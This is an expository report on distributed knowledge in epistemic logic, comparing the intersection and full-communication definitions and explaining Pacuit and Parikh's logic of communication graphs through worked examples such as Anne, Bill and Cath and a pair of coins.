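# Distributed Knowledge and Communication Graphs

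## What do knowledge, a group's knowledge and a communication graph mean here?

Distributed knowledge comes from epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and reasoning about what others know. A group has distributed knowledge of a statement if its members' combined information is enough to establish it, whether or not any member could establish it alone. In the standard example, Anne knows that p is true, and Bill knows that if p is true then q is true. Neither knows that q is true, but they could deduce it by combining what they know.

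Whether anybody works it out depends on who can get information from whom. A communication graph shows this as a set of agents, with an arrow wherever there is a channel between two of them. An agent can be a person, a player in a game, or a processor in a computer network, and has only its own memory and the messages that reach it. Computer scientists developed much of the theory for computer networks, and game theorists and economists use nearly the same mathematics for people with private information.

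*Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026) adds a third person, Cath, to Anne and Bill. A small version of that story is enough to define all the terms that follow.

### What one agent knows

Only p and q matter in the story, and each is either true or false, so there are four possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. Suppose somebody has told Anne whether p is true, has told Bill whether "if p then q" is true, and has told Cath nothing. All three know who was told about what, but not what the others heard. In fact p and q are both true, so world 1 in the table is the actual one. Logicians count "if p then q" as false only when p is true and q is false, so Bill, who heard that it is true, can exclude only world 2.

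| World | p | q | Anne | Bill | Cath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | true | true | possible | possible | possible |
| 2 | true | false | possible | excluded | possible |
| 3 | false | true | excluded | possible | possible |
| 4 | false | false | excluded | possible | possible |

The setup above differs from the published one in one respect. Balbiani and colleagues describe all three people as aware from the start that Anne knows p and that Bill knows the implication. Read strictly, this means that Cath already knows q. Nobody can know a falsehood, so if Cath knows that Anne knows p, Cath knows p herself. She likewise knows the implication, and therefore q. In the version above, Cath knows only that Anne knows *whether* p is true, so she knows neither p nor the implication.

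The table shows what the agents can exclude when world 1 is actual. A full model also needs to cover the other worlds, because Cath, for example, considers them all possible. Each agent a therefore has an indistinguishability relation, written ~a, which links two worlds when a cannot tell them apart from the information a has. Anne's relation links 1 with 2, and 3 with 4. Bill's links 1, 3 and 4 with one another and leaves 2 on its own. Cath's links all the worlds with one another. Every relation also links each world to itself.

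K_a φ, "agent a knows φ", is true at a world w exactly when φ is true at every world that ~a links to w. The idea goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, and *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) gives its modern form. For Anne, world 1 is linked to worlds 1 and 2. At world 1 she knows p, because it is true in both, but not q, which is false in world 2. For Bill, world 1 is linked to worlds 1, 3 and 4. At world 1 he knows the implication, because it holds in all three, but not q, which is false in world 4.

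The same rule covers knowledge about knowledge. In all four worlds, Anne knows whether p is true, so Cath knows that Anne knows whether p is true. A ground formula is a statement about the world only, such as "p and q". Communication cannot change whether a ground formula is true, but it can change whether a statement about someone's knowledge is true.

This is an idealised sort of knowledge. The indistinguishability relations are equivalence relations, meaning that every world is linked to itself, links run both ways, and two links in a row make a link. So whatever an agent knows is true, and agents know what they know and what they don't know. They also know every logical consequence of what they know. *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of *Reasoning About Knowledge* by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, describes this knowledge as external, meaning that an observer ascribes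 it to the agents without assuming that they compute it or could answer questions about it. The idealisation is useful here because inference takes no time. Bill knows q as soon as he learns p, so any difficulty in the story must come from moving the information.

### What a group knows

"Everyone in G knows φ", written E_G φ, holds when each member of the group G knows φ. This requires φ to be true in every world that at least one member still considers possible, that is, in the union of the members' sets of possible worlds. At world 1, Anne considers worlds 1 and 2 possible and Bill considers 1, 3 and 4 possible, so the union for the two of them is all four worlds. The only ground formulas they both know are therefore trivial ones such as "p or not p".

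Common knowledge, C_G φ, is stronger. It requires that everyone in G knows φ, that everyone in G knows that everyone in G knows φ, and so on without end. World 1 does not show how this differs from E_G φ, because the union already includes every world, but world 2 does. Suppose world 2 is the actual world, so p is true and q is false. Anne has heard that p is true. Bill has heard that the implication is false, which is possible only if p is true and q is false, so he knows p too. But Anne cannot tell world 2 from world 1, where Bill does not know p. She therefore does not know that Bill knows p, so p is not common knowledge even though both of them know it.

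The failure arises because Anne's relation links world 2 to world 1 and Bill's links world 1 to world 3, where p is false. In general, C_G φ holds when φ is true at every world that can be reached from the actual world by a chain of links of any length, where each link belongs to some member of G.

A group G has distributed knowledge of φ, written D_G φ, when φ is true in every world that no member of G can rule out. Anne rules out worlds 3 and 4 and Bill rules out world 2, so only world 1 remains. Since q is true there, Anne and Bill have distributed knowledge of q. The remaining worlds are the intersection of the sets of worlds that each member considers possible, which is why many authors call this operator and its relatives "intersection modalities".

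| Notion | Relation to follow | Worlds to check from world 1 | Worlds to check from world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E_G, everyone knows | union of the members' relations | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| C_G, common knowledge | chains of the members' links | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| D_G, distributed knowledge | intersection of the members' relations | 1 | 2 |

The fewer worlds a statement must be true in, the easier the condition is to meet. So for any member a of the group, C_G φ implies E_G φ, which implies K_a φ, which implies D_G φ, which implies φ. The converses do not hold in general. *Introduction and Overview* describes common knowledge as what "any fool" in the society knows, a phrase from the computer scientist John McCarthy, and distributed knowledge as what a "wise man" would know if he had complete knowledge of what each member knows.

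Adding people to a group never reduces its distributed knowledge, because each new member can only exclude more worlds, and never increases its common knowledge, because each new member brings new links for the chains. Adding Cath to Anne and Bill leaves their distributed knowledge unchanged, since she excludes no world. She also cannot replace either of them, because Anne and Cath have distributed knowledge of p but not of q, and Bill and Cath have distributed knowledge only of the implication.

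D_G φ can be true even when no one in the group knows φ. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give an example with two mothers, Alice and Betty, whose daughters may each be at the playground or at the library. A girl who is alone at the playground is supposed to phone her mother, and neither phone rings. Alice concludes that if her daughter is at the playground, Betty's is too, and Betty concludes the converse. Together they can infer that the girls are in the same place, which neither knows alone, but they can't tell which place it is. Pooling their knowledge narrows four possible worlds to two, whereas in Anne and Bill's case it happened to leave only one.

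Game theorists and economists usually represent the same model with partitions. Each agent's relation divides the set of worlds into cells, and the agent knows which cell contains the actual world but not which world in that cell is actual. Anne's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Bill's are {1, 3, 4} and {2}. *Reasoning About Knowledge* shows that distributed knowledge corresponds to the coarsest partition that refines all the members' partitions, here {1}, {2} and {3, 4}. Common knowledge corresponds to the finest partition that all of them refine, here a single cell containing all four worlds. Whether Anne and Bill can settle q by pooling what they know depends on which world is actual. If p were false, pooling would leave them with {3, 4}, and q would stay open.

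This report uses the intersection definition of "distributed knowledge", which is the usual one. Some logicians instead require that φ follow from statements the members know and can put into words.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that a society can hold knowledge that none of its members holds is older than the logic of distributed knowledge. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the facts an economy runs on exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate individuals, so no central planner can take them as given. He thought the crucial problem for any theory of the economic process was how that knowledge reaches the people who make plans, and his answer was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users all over the world economise on it, most of them without learning what happened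 to the supply.

Hayek's dispersed knowledge is not quite the same as the logicians' distributed knowledge. The pieces of knowledge he describes can contradict one another. This is impossible in the logic because every agent's knowledge is true, which means that no agent excludes the actual world and it remains possible when their knowledge is pooled. A price also conveys very little of what the people whose decisions shape it know, whereas distributed knowledge is defined as what would follow from everything the agents know.

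Three decades later, philosophers took up the question through the phrase "it is known that p". Bernard Williams had remarked that if something is known then surely somebody must know it, but had also noticed that this apparent platitude has strange consequences. Hilpinen (1977), in *Remarks on Personal and Impersonal Knowledge*, examined the contrast between "it is known that p" and "a knows that p". He allowed a group's joint knowledge to extend only to what its members' knowledge *deductively* implies. If their combined evidence merely made a conclusion probable, the conclusion would not count as known until somebody actually drew it. Anne and Bill's q passes this test because it follows deductively from p and the implication.

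The version that caught on came from computer science. Halpern and Moses (1990) wanted to reason about what processors in a network know. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, which first appeared in 1984, treats a group as one imaginary agent whose view combines those of all the members. This agent can tell two situations apart if any member can, and what it knows is the group's distributed knowledge. Halpern and Moses first called this "implicit knowledge", but other authors were already using that phrase for something else, so they changed it to "distributed knowledge", a name Jan Pachl suggested. Older papers may therefore use another name for the same idea, and "group knowledge" and "collective knowledge" also occur.

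### Who can read whom

None of the definitions so far involves communication. *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) describes distributed knowledge as hypothetical, because a group has distributed knowledge of φ if its members *could* learn φ by combining what they know. Anne and Bill have distributed knowledge of q even if they live on different continents and never speak.

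A communication graph represents the channels between agents as a directed graph, with agents as nodes and arrows, or edges, between them. An edge from i to j means that i can read j, so information flows from j to i, *against* the arrow. The first logic of communication graphs uses this convention. It also fits the reading map in *Learning What Others Know* (Baltag and Smets, 2021), which assigns to each agent the set of agents whose information that agent accesses in one round of sharing, always including the agent's own. Drawing an edge from each agent to every member of its assigned set turns the map into a graph. However, a reading map describes what agents do read in a given round, whereas an edge in a communication graph means only that one agent is able to read another, perhaps many times and perhaps never.

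Papers may draw edges in different directions, so it helps to check the direction before comparing their results. In *Information Flow on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, Donders, More and Naumov write of messages sent over edges, and it is natural to draw a message's arrow from sender to receiver. That convention reverses every edge, so a graph in which one agent can read everyone becomes a graph in which everyone can read that agent. A theorem about one of these graphs may not hold for the other.

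A group can hold enough information to derive a fact even if the graph doesn't let every member learn it. Suppose the only edge runs from Anne to Bill. Anne can read Bill's implication, combine it with p and learn q, but Bill learns nothing new. Suppose instead that there are two edges, from Cath to Anne and from Cath to Bill. Cath can then learn q even though she started with none of the information, while Anne and Bill, who held all of it between them, cannot. Anne and Bill have the same distributed knowledge at the start in both cases.

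The order of reading also matters. If Cath can read Anne and Anne can read Bill, q can reach Cath through Anne, but only if Anne reads Bill first. If Cath reads Anne before then, she gets only p and has to read Anne again afterwards to get q. Telling these cases apart requires the history, which is the sequence of communication events so far, as well as the graph.

Halpern and Moses use the term "fact discovery" for the step from distributed knowledge to knowledge that some member actually has. Their example is deadlock, in which processors are stuck waiting for one another. The facts that add up to a deadlock are spread over the machines, so the system has distributed knowledge of it from the start, and a detection algorithm must make at least one processor know. Distributed, individual and common knowledge can differ when processors have separate memories. Halpern and Moses also describe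 a setting in which all the processors share a single memory and their knowledge consists of what is in it. The three kinds of knowledge then coincide, so there is nothing to discover.

Some distributed knowledge can never become known to every member of a group, however they communicate. For example, the statement "p is true and Bill does not know it" is true in world 1. Anne does not know that the statement is true, because she cannot rule out world 2, where Bill knows p. Anne and Bill have distributed knowledge of it, because their combined information leaves only world 1. If Anne reads Bill, she learns that the statement is true. Bill can never know it, because he would have to know p, which would make the statement false.

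## When does a group count as having distributed knowledge?

There are two ways to explain why Anne and Bill have distributed knowledge of q. The first is that between them they can exclude every world where q is false. The second is that q follows from two statements they know, "p" and "if p then q". Logicians have turned each explanation into a definition. The two definitions give the same answer for q but different answers in other cases.

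### Excluding worlds or stating formulas

Under the standard intersection definition, a group G has distributed knowledge of φ if φ is true in every world that no member of G can exclude. Under the full-communication definition, G has distributed knowledge of φ if the formulas known by at least one member together entail φ. This means that φ is true wherever all of those formulas are true, in this model or any other.

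In *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed*, van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer argue that if a group knows something, its members should be able to establish it by communicating. They call this the principle of full communication. They imagine three computer scientists who each know one of three lemmas that together prove a theorem. If the three could not combine their lemmas into a proof, it would be unclear why the theorem should count as distributed knowledge.

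They first tried 64 ways of stating the principle inside a proof system. The principle holds trivially in 49 of them and fails in the other 15. One of the failures shows why the definition has to apply to each world separately. Suppose the only premise is that Anne knows p or Bill knows p. Anne and Bill have distributed knowledge of p either way, but no single pair of formulas works in every situation that fits the premise, because sometimes p has to come from Anne and sometimes from Bill.

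The formulas that members contribute may describe the world and one another's knowledge, but they may not contain D_G itself. If they could, whether p is distributed knowledge could depend on whether p is distributed knowledge. Galimullin and Kuijer construct a model with six worlds in which either answer is consistent, so the definition would not determine which is correct.

Full communication always implies intersection. If Anne knows a formula, it is true in every world she considers possible, which includes every world that nobody in the group can exclude. The same goes for what Bill knows. Anything their formulas together entail is therefore true in all those worlds.

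The converse fails. Roelofsen's *Exploring Logical Perspectives on Distributed Information and its Dynamics* (2005) gives a counterexample with four worlds, simpler than the original one with six. The model is an abstract diagram, but an example with two coins fits it exactly. Anne and Bill each toss a coin and look only at their own. Let p now be the statement that the coins match, and suppose both show heads, so w is the actual world.

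| World | Anne's coin | Bill's coin | p (the coins match) | Anne | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | heads | heads | true | possible | possible |
| x | heads | tails | false | possible | excluded |
| y | tails | heads | false | excluded | possible |
| z | tails | tails | true | excluded | excluded |

When Anne and Bill pool what they can exclude, only w is left, so by the intersection definition they have distributed knowledge that the coins match.

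Now suppose their language has p as its only statement about the world, with no words for heads or tails. Neither of them knows p. They can still talk about what they know, but this doesn't help, because the same formulas are true in w and z, and the same formulas are true in x and y. We can prove this by building formulas up step by step. The statement p has the same truth value in w as in z, and in x as in y, and "not" and "and" preserve this agreement. "Anne knows φ" is true in w exactly when φ is true in w and x, and it is true in z exactly when φ is true in z and y. These two conditions are equivalent if φ has the same truth value in w as in z, and in x as in y. The same argument works for x and y, and for Bill.

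So anything Anne knows in w is true in w and x, and therefore in z and y as well. The same goes for Bill, so every formula they could tell each other is true in all four worlds. Since these formulas are all true in x, where the coins don't match, they can't entail p.

Adding a statement h, "Anne's coin shows heads", to the language would change this. Anne could then say h, and Bill, who sees heads on his own coin, could say "h if and only if p". Together these statements entail p.

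The disagreement is therefore about how the members may share. Galimullin and Kuijer point out that the intersection definition gives the right answer if agents can merge their databases or point at the worlds they consider impossible. Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, similarly assume that if one agent can tell two worlds apart, some mechanism will let the others do so too. This assumption seems reasonable for coins, since people who can see a coin can usually describe it. It is less reasonable for processors that can only exchange messages in a fixed format, because the format may have no way to express a difference that a processor can detect.

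### When the two definitions agree

Van der Hoek and colleagues showed that agreement is guaranteed if the model is finite and distinguishing, meaning that for any two different worlds some formula is true in one and false in the other. In such a model, the formulas that separate one world from each of the others, joined with "and", describe that world alone. Joining these descriptions with "or" can then describe any set of worlds, so each agent can state in a formula exactly which worlds to exclude.

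The proof uses this to specify what each member says. It starts with one member, say Anne. For each other member, it constructs a formula describing the worlds that Anne considers possible but the other member can exclude. That member knows the formula is false. Anne knows that if all these formulas are false, then φ is true, because φ holds in every remaining world. Together, these statements entail φ. In the original story about p and q, Anne considers worlds 1 and 2 possible, and Bill can exclude world 2, where p is true and q is false. Bill says "it is not the case that p is true and q is false", and Anne says "if that is so, then q".

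The pair of coins shows that finiteness alone is not enough, since no formula separates w from z. To show that a model also needs to be finite, van der Hoek and colleagues offered an infinite distinguishing model, but they conceded that it is not generally an ordinary model, because the group may be able to exclude more worlds than its members can between them. An infinite model that Galimullin and Kuijer built for a different purpose supplies the missing example. In terms of coins, Anne and Bill each toss infinitely many times, and the language has a separate statement for each result. Another statement, r, is true if and only if Anne's results match Bill's on every toss. Every toss comes up tails.

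Any two worlds here differ in the result of some toss, so the model is distinguishing. If Anne and Bill pool what they can exclude, only one world remains, and r is true in it. But r does not follow from the formulas they know. Epistemic logic is compact, so if a set of formulas entails something, some finite subset of it does too. Finitely many formulas mention only finitely many tosses, and they don't rule out that the results differ on a later toss. No formula can express that r is true only if *all* the tosses match.

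These conditions are sufficient for the two definitions to agree, but not necessary. For example, if two worlds are exact duplicates and no agent can tell them apart, no formula separates them, but this causes no disagreement. Roelofsen attributes the disagreement to a mismatch between the worlds an agent can exclude and the formulas the agent knows. In the four-world model, every formula Anne knows in w is also true in y, yet she can exclude y. He calls a model tight if this never happens. The two definitions agree in every model that is both tight and saturated, where saturated means that any set of formulas consistent with what an agent knows is true in some world the agent considers possible. Finite distinguishing models are a special case.

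Roelofsen also found a necessary and sufficient condition for the definitions to agree throughout a model on formulas without D_G. For every group in every world, each formula consistent with what the members know must be true in some world that none of them can exclude. This condition nearly restates the principle of full communication, so tightness probably explains more, even though it is not necessary for agreement.

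### The axioms, and what happens when a group grows

Ågotnes and Wáng list the axioms for D_G under the intersection definition. In the table, → means "if … then", ↔ means "if and only if" and ¬ means "not".

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D_G (φ → ψ) → (D_G φ → D_G ψ) | Distributed knowledge includes its own logical consequences. |
| D_G φ → φ | Distributed knowledge is true. |
| ¬D_G φ → D_G ¬D_G φ | If φ is not distributed knowledge, then that fact is. |
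| K_a φ ↔ D_{a} φ | For a group of one, distributed knowledge is just knowledge. |
| D_G φ → D_H φ, if every member of G is in H | A larger group has at least as much distributed knowledge. |

These axioms, together with the usual axioms and rules for individual knowledge, are sound and complete, meaning they prove exactly the formulas true in every world of every model. The fourth axiom lets Baltag and Smets treat individual knowledge as a special case of D, so they need no separate operator for it.

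The last axiom expresses monotonicity in G. It compares two groups at the same moment, and does not mean that distributed knowledge grows as people talk. By contraposition, if a whole organisation lacks distributed knowledge of φ, so does every committee within it, and there is no point in searching for a committee that has it.

The axioms imply that Anne and Bill have distributed knowledge of q. Anne knows p, so the group containing only Anne has distributed knowledge of p, and by monotonicity so does the group of both. In the same way, the two have distributed knowledge of "if p then q". By the first axiom, they then have distributed knowledge of q. Van der Hoek and colleagues generalize this pattern into the rule that if some formulas together imply φ, and each is known to a member of the group, then the group has distributed knowledge of φ. They prove that this rule can replace the axiom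 that a group has distributed knowledge of whatever a member knows.

D_G φ is a theorem only if φ is, and in that case every agent knows φ too. A group therefore never knows more than its members by logic alone. Any extra knowledge has to come from facts that some members have learned and others haven't.

The axioms do not fully determine the intersection. Van der Hoek and colleagues note that the axioms also hold in models where the group can exclude worlds that no member can exclude, and that no formula in this language rules out such models. People who accept the axioms can therefore still disagree about where a group's knowledge comes from.

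### Why distributed knowledge looks back

By either definition, a group can have distributed knowledge of something that one of its members can never know, such as "p is true and Bill does not know it" in the original story. A smaller model makes it easier to see what this means for D_G. Suppose Bill has heard that p is true and Anne has heard nothing. The model has two worlds. The actual world is u, where p is true, and the other is v, where p is false. Only Bill can tell them apart.

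The sentence "p is true, and Anne does not know p" is called a Moore sentence, after G. E. Moore. It is true in u, because p is true there and Anne considers v possible. Bill can exclude v, so only u remains when they pool their information, and they therefore have distributed knowledge of the Moore sentence. They also have it under the full-communication definition, because Bill knows p, Anne knows that she doesn't know p, and the two things they know together entail the Moore sentence.

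Anne can never know the sentence "p is true and Anne does not know p", however much she talks with Bill, because she would have to know p, and that would make the second half of the sentence false.

This is a problem for a common explanation of distributed knowledge. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues, for example, describe it as the knowledge that would emerge if the agents in a group could communicate. Ågotnes and Wáng use the Moore sentence to argue that explanations of this kind are often inaccurate. They attribute the inaccuracy to how one evaluates D_G φ. One first finds the worlds that no member can exclude, then checks φ in those worlds, but in the *original* model, where everyone still has only their initial information. In u, Anne still considers v possible, because the evaluation doesn't remove that possibility.

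Galimullin and Kuijer therefore call distributed knowledge backward-looking. A group has distributed knowledge of φ if its members, by combining what they know, could discover that φ *was* true before they combined it. Anne can learn from Bill that p was true and that she didn't know it, but she can't know that p is true and that she doesn't know it. The tense makes no difference for ground formulas such as q, because talking doesn't change whether they are true.

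Ågotnes and Wáng accept the standard definition and suggest reading it as the knowledge of a third party who has access to what each member of the group knows. If Cath reads both Anne and Bill and tells Anne nothing, then Cath knows the Moore sentence in the present tense, and it stays true. Ågotnes and Wáng add a separate operator, R_G, for what the members themselves know after pooling their information. It updates their information and then evaluates the formula. In u, Anne knows p after that update, so the Moore sentence is then false. Balbiani and colleagues note that both operators assume synchrony; without a shared clock, things become more complicated.

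### Twelve definitions and five kinds of distributed knowledge

"Combining what they know" can mean many things, even if everyone agrees to look back. Galimullin and Kuijer break it into four choices:

- Do the members share formulas, or do they pass on their information in some way that doesn't depend on language?
- If they share formulas, does each member get one formula, or a whole set, which may be infinite?
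- Do they all speak at once, or in turn? If in turn, can somebody still speak after infinitely many turns have gone by?
- Does one member have to learn φ, or do all of them?

Some combinations make no sense. For example, without formulas there is nothing to count or order. That leaves 12 definitions: two without language, four in which members state formulas at the same time, and six in which they take turns.

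Many of the differences do not matter, because while one person sends a message, the other can say what they would learn from it. Suppose Anne tells Bill p while Bill says nothing informative. Bill already knows that if p is true then q is, so he learns q, but Anne does not. If Bill had said at the same moment, "if you told me p, I would learn that q is true", Anne would have learned that p implies q. Since she knows p, she would have learned q as well.

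Suppose each member states a single formula, and Bill would learn φ from what everybody says. Then he knows before anyone speaks that if all those statements are true, φ is true. He can add this conditional to his own statement, and everyone will learn φ. So in this case it makes no difference whether one member or every member has to learn φ.

Turn-taking doesn't matter either. If Bill says "q" only after Anne says "p", he could have said "if p then q" without waiting. Replacing every statement with a conditional like this lets everybody speak at once, with the same result. All four single-formula definitions are therefore equivalent. They are also equivalent to full communication. That definition appears to allow infinitely many formulas, but by compactness finitely many are always enough, and each member can join the ones they know into a single formula. Galimullin and Kuijer warn that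 this last equivalence fails for languages that aren't compact, such as epistemic logic with common knowledge.

The trick begins to fail once members can contribute infinitely many formulas, because "if you told me all of this" would have to be infinitely long. The 12 definitions then fall into five classes, which the table lists from hardest to easiest to satisfy. Each row implies every row below it but none above it.

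| How members share | Who must learn φ | Definitions in the class |
|---|---|---|
| One formula each, at once or in turn | one or all | 4 |
| Sets of formulas, at once or over an endless series of turns | all | 2 |
| Sets of formulas, at once or over an endless series of turns | at least one | 2 |
| Sets of formulas, with turns that can continue after an endless series | one or all | 2 |
| All information, without language | one or all | 2 |

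The infinite coin game separates the first two rows. If Anne lists all her results and Bill lists all of his, both learn that every toss matches. They can't learn this from a single formula each. The infinite lists also do better than full communication, which also allows infinitely many formulas, because full communication requires φ to follow from the formulas in *every* model. Anne and Bill use each other's lists to cross out worlds in their own model, where r goes with a perfect match. This relies on background knowledge that they can't put into a formula.

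If two people differ in this background knowledge, one may learn something that the other doesn't. Suppose r now depends on whether the number of mismatches is even or odd. Bill knows that r is true if the number is even, but Anne doesn't know whether r requires an even or an odd number. They list their results simultaneously, and there are no mismatches. Bill learns that r is true, but Anne doesn't. Bill can't explain the rule to her, because no formula expresses that the number of mismatches among infinitely many tosses is even. He also can't just tell her r, because he learns it only when the lists are complete, and by then both have finished speaking. An endless series of turns doesn't help, since every turn has only finitely many turns before it.

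Letting someone speak *after* the endless series solves this problem. Bill takes one more turn and says "r", so in the fourth row it again makes no difference whether one member or all must learn φ. The extra turns also make new conversations possible. In Galimullin and Kuijer's example, Anne has infinitely many pieces of information, and Bill and Cath each have a private rule for interpreting them, which they can't express. They have nothing useful to say until Anne has finished. Then both state their results, which are also infinitely many, and everyone learns the answer only after that.

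The last two rows differ in the example of the two coins. However long Anne and Bill talk, they can only state formulas that are true in all four worlds.

Three of these four gaps appear only in infinite models. In a finite model, any set of formulas rules out only finitely many worlds, so a single formula can rule out the same ones, and only finitely many turns can make any difference. The first four rows are therefore equivalent in finite models. The remaining gap concerns the original question of whether the members can express what they know, and it also disappears if the model is distinguishing. Galimullin and Kuijer do not choose among the five versions, but they note that only the intersection version has a complete set of axioms so far.

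### Agents who don't know what they don't know

All of these definitions were designed for agents with perfect insight into their own knowledge. *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* (Crescenzi, 2023) drops this assumption and finds that the intersection can then attribute too *little* knowledge to a group.

His opening example has two states of the world, 1 and 2. Carol can never tell which is actual. In state 1, Bob knows which state it is, but in state 2 he considers both possible. A more reflective person would notice that he always recognises state 1, so if he didn't recognise it, he would conclude that he was in state 2. Bob never draws this conclusion because he lacks negative introspection, the ability to know that he doesn't know something.

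In state 2, neither Carol nor Bob can rule out any state, so by the intersection definition they have no distributed knowledge of which state it is. But if Bob tells Carol everything he knows, she can notice that his report doesn't include "it is state 1", infer that it must be state 2, and tell Bob. This inference depends on Carol knowing what Bob would have known in each state, and on his report being complete. Crescenzi builds both conditions into the model by assuming that agents are honest and share what they know or would know in every possible state.

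Agents in his model may have full introspection, only positive introspection (they know what they know, but not always what they don't), or neither. How much they learn from others also depends on the order in which they reason. They can merge everyone's knowledge and then reflect on the result, or reflect on each person's knowledge separately and then merge. They can also draw logical consequences at different points. This gives seven types of agent, three with only positive introspection, three with full introspection and one with neither. Some types can make every inference that another can, while others are incomparable because each can make inferences that the other would miss.

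Crescenzi proves that only two cases can arise. In the first, some member can make every inference that any other member can. Everyone else reports to this member, who has all the group's distributed knowledge after one round. This fits van der Hoek and colleagues' description of group knowledge as what a single agent would know after hearing from all the others. In the second case, no single member can make all these inferences, but two members together can, and they may need a second round.

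An example with three agents and four states shows why. In state 3, the first agent knows that the state is 3 or 4. In state 4, the first agent doesn't know this. An attentive listener can therefore infer that the state is 3 if the first agent knows "3 or 4". The second agent, who has only positive introspection, reflects before drawing other consequences and so notices this difference. The third agent has full introspection but starts by combining everyone's information, which implies "3 or 4" in both states, so the difference is lost. After one round, the second agent can recognise state 3 but not state 4, and the third can recognise neither. Nobody in the group could have identified state 4 from the initial reports alone, but in the second round the third agent hears what the second has worked out and reasons, as Carol did, that if the second agent doesn't recognise state 3, the state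 must be 4.

None of this affects agents with full introspection. If everyone's initial knowledge forms a partition, as it does for Anne, Bill and Cath, Crescenzi's distributed knowledge is the intersection, whatever order they think in. In the example with the pair of coins, his definition therefore agrees with intersection rather than full communication, because his agents can share knowledge of any set of states, whether or not a formula describes it.

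Crescenzi also departs from the backward-looking tradition by evaluating statements about knowledge according to what the agents know after they have communicated. In state 2, "Carol knows that it is state 2" is false before she talks to Bob and true afterwards, so he counts it as distributed knowledge. By the same convention, Anne and Bill do not have distributed knowledge of "p is true, and Anne does not know p", because Anne knows p after they talk.

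## How does the logic of communication graphs work?

When Cath could read Anne and Anne could read Bill, q reached Cath only if Anne read Bill before Cath read Anne. In *The Logic of Communication Graphs*, Pacuit and Parikh (2005) gave a logic for such problems. Its formulas express what each agent knows now and what each could learn if the agents read one another along the edges of a fixed graph. They returned to the subject in a book chapter, *Reasoning about Communication Graphs* (2007).

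### From effort to reading

The logic extends Topologic, which Moss and Parikh introduced in 1992 for a single agent who learns by making an effort. Pacuit's *Knowledge in strategic situations* lists measuring something, doing a calculation and watching a computation as examples of effort.

Topologic describes a situation by a pair (x, U), where x is the actual world and U is a set of worlds, including x, that fit what the agent has observed so far. Kφ, "the agent knows φ", is true if φ is true at every world in U. Topologic adds the operator ◇, and ◇φ is true if the agent can shrink U to a smaller set, still containing x, so that φ becomes true. Suppose someone knows that a rod is between 10 and 12 centimetres long. A better ruler might narrow this to between 10.9 and 11.1, and the person would then know that the rod is shorter than 11.5. Each model lists the sets that the agent's observations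 can produce, and logicians call the worlds together with this list a subset space.

Effort changes what the agent knows but not the world itself, so ground formulas never change their truth value. The formula φ → ◇Kφ therefore means that if φ is true, the agent can find it out.

Pacuit and Parikh replace measuring with reading what other agents know. The corresponding formula, K_j φ → ◇K_i φ, means that if j knows φ, then i can come to know it. With several agents, a set of worlds is no longer enough to describe what has been observed, because agents may be unsure which readings have taken place, and this affects what they know about one another. Pacuit and Parikh therefore pair the actual world with a history instead of a set U.

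### Which events are legal

The model has a finite set of atoms, which are basic statements such as p and q. Each agent initially knows the truth values of some atoms. Two agents may know the value of the same atom, and some atoms may have values that no agent knows. It is common knowledge which atoms' values each agent starts with and what the graph looks like, so only the truth values are private. Anne would fit this model because she starts with the value of p. Bill would not, because he starts with "if p then q", which is not an atom, although an agent can learn such a formula later by reading.

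An event (i, j, φ) means that i reads the ground formula φ from j. Pacuit and Parikh suggest imagining that j keeps a website listing every ground fact j currently knows. If the graph has an edge from i to j, i can visit the site without j noticing.

Nobody can read from j something that j doesn't know, so some sequences of events are impossible. The empty history is legal in every world. When a history H is legal in world w, adding (i, j, φ) keeps it legal if the graph has an edge from i to j and j knows φ after H.

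Every formula is true or false at a pair (w, H), where w is a world and H is a history that is legal in w:

- An atom is true at (w, H) if it is true in w.
- K_i φ is true at (w, H) if φ is true at every legal pair (v, H′) that i cannot tell from (w, H). Agent i cannot tell the two pairs apart if w and v give the same values to the atoms that i started with, and i has read the same things from the same agents in the same order in H and H′.
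- ◇φ is true at (w, H) if φ is true at (w, H′) for some legal H′ that continues H. Doing nothing counts as a continuation.
- □φ is true at (w, H) if φ is true after every legal continuation of H.

Whether a history is legal depends on what agents know, and what they know depends on which histories are legal. Pacuit and Parikh call this a mutual recursion, but they do not prove that it always ends. That it ends isn't obvious, because the agents have no clock. An agent who has read nothing must allow for histories in which others have read a great deal, and these may be longer than the actual history. In a graph without loops, the recursion ends because one can first work out what the agents who read nobody know, then what the agents who read only them know, and so on.

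### A chain of three agents

Suppose agent 1 can read agent 2, and agent 2 can read agent 3. The only atom, p, is true, and only agent 3 initially knows its value.

| History | Legal? | Who knows p afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has happened | Yes | 3 |
| 2 reads p from 3 | Yes | 2 and 3 |
| 2 reads p from 3, then 1 reads p from 2 | Yes | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 1 reads p from 2 | No, because 2 does not know p | |
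| 1 reads p from 2, then 2 reads p from 3 | No, because the first step is illegal | |
| 1 reads p from 3 | No, because there is no edge | |
| 2 reads "not p" from 3 | No, because 3 does not know "not p" | |

At the start, agent 2 cannot tell the actual situation from one in which p is false and nothing has happened, so agent 2 does not know p and agent 1 cannot yet read it from agent 2. But agent 1 could come to know p, so ◇K_1 p is true from the beginning.

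The formula K_1 p → K_2 p is true at every legal pair, so 2 knows p whenever 1 does. Suppose 1 knows p. Agent 1 started with nothing and can read only 2. If 1 had read nothing from 2, or only trivial formulas such as "p or not p", then 1 could not rule out that p is false. So 1 must have read p from 2, which was legal only if 2 knew p at the time. Agent 2 still knows p, because further reading can only help 2 exclude more worlds.

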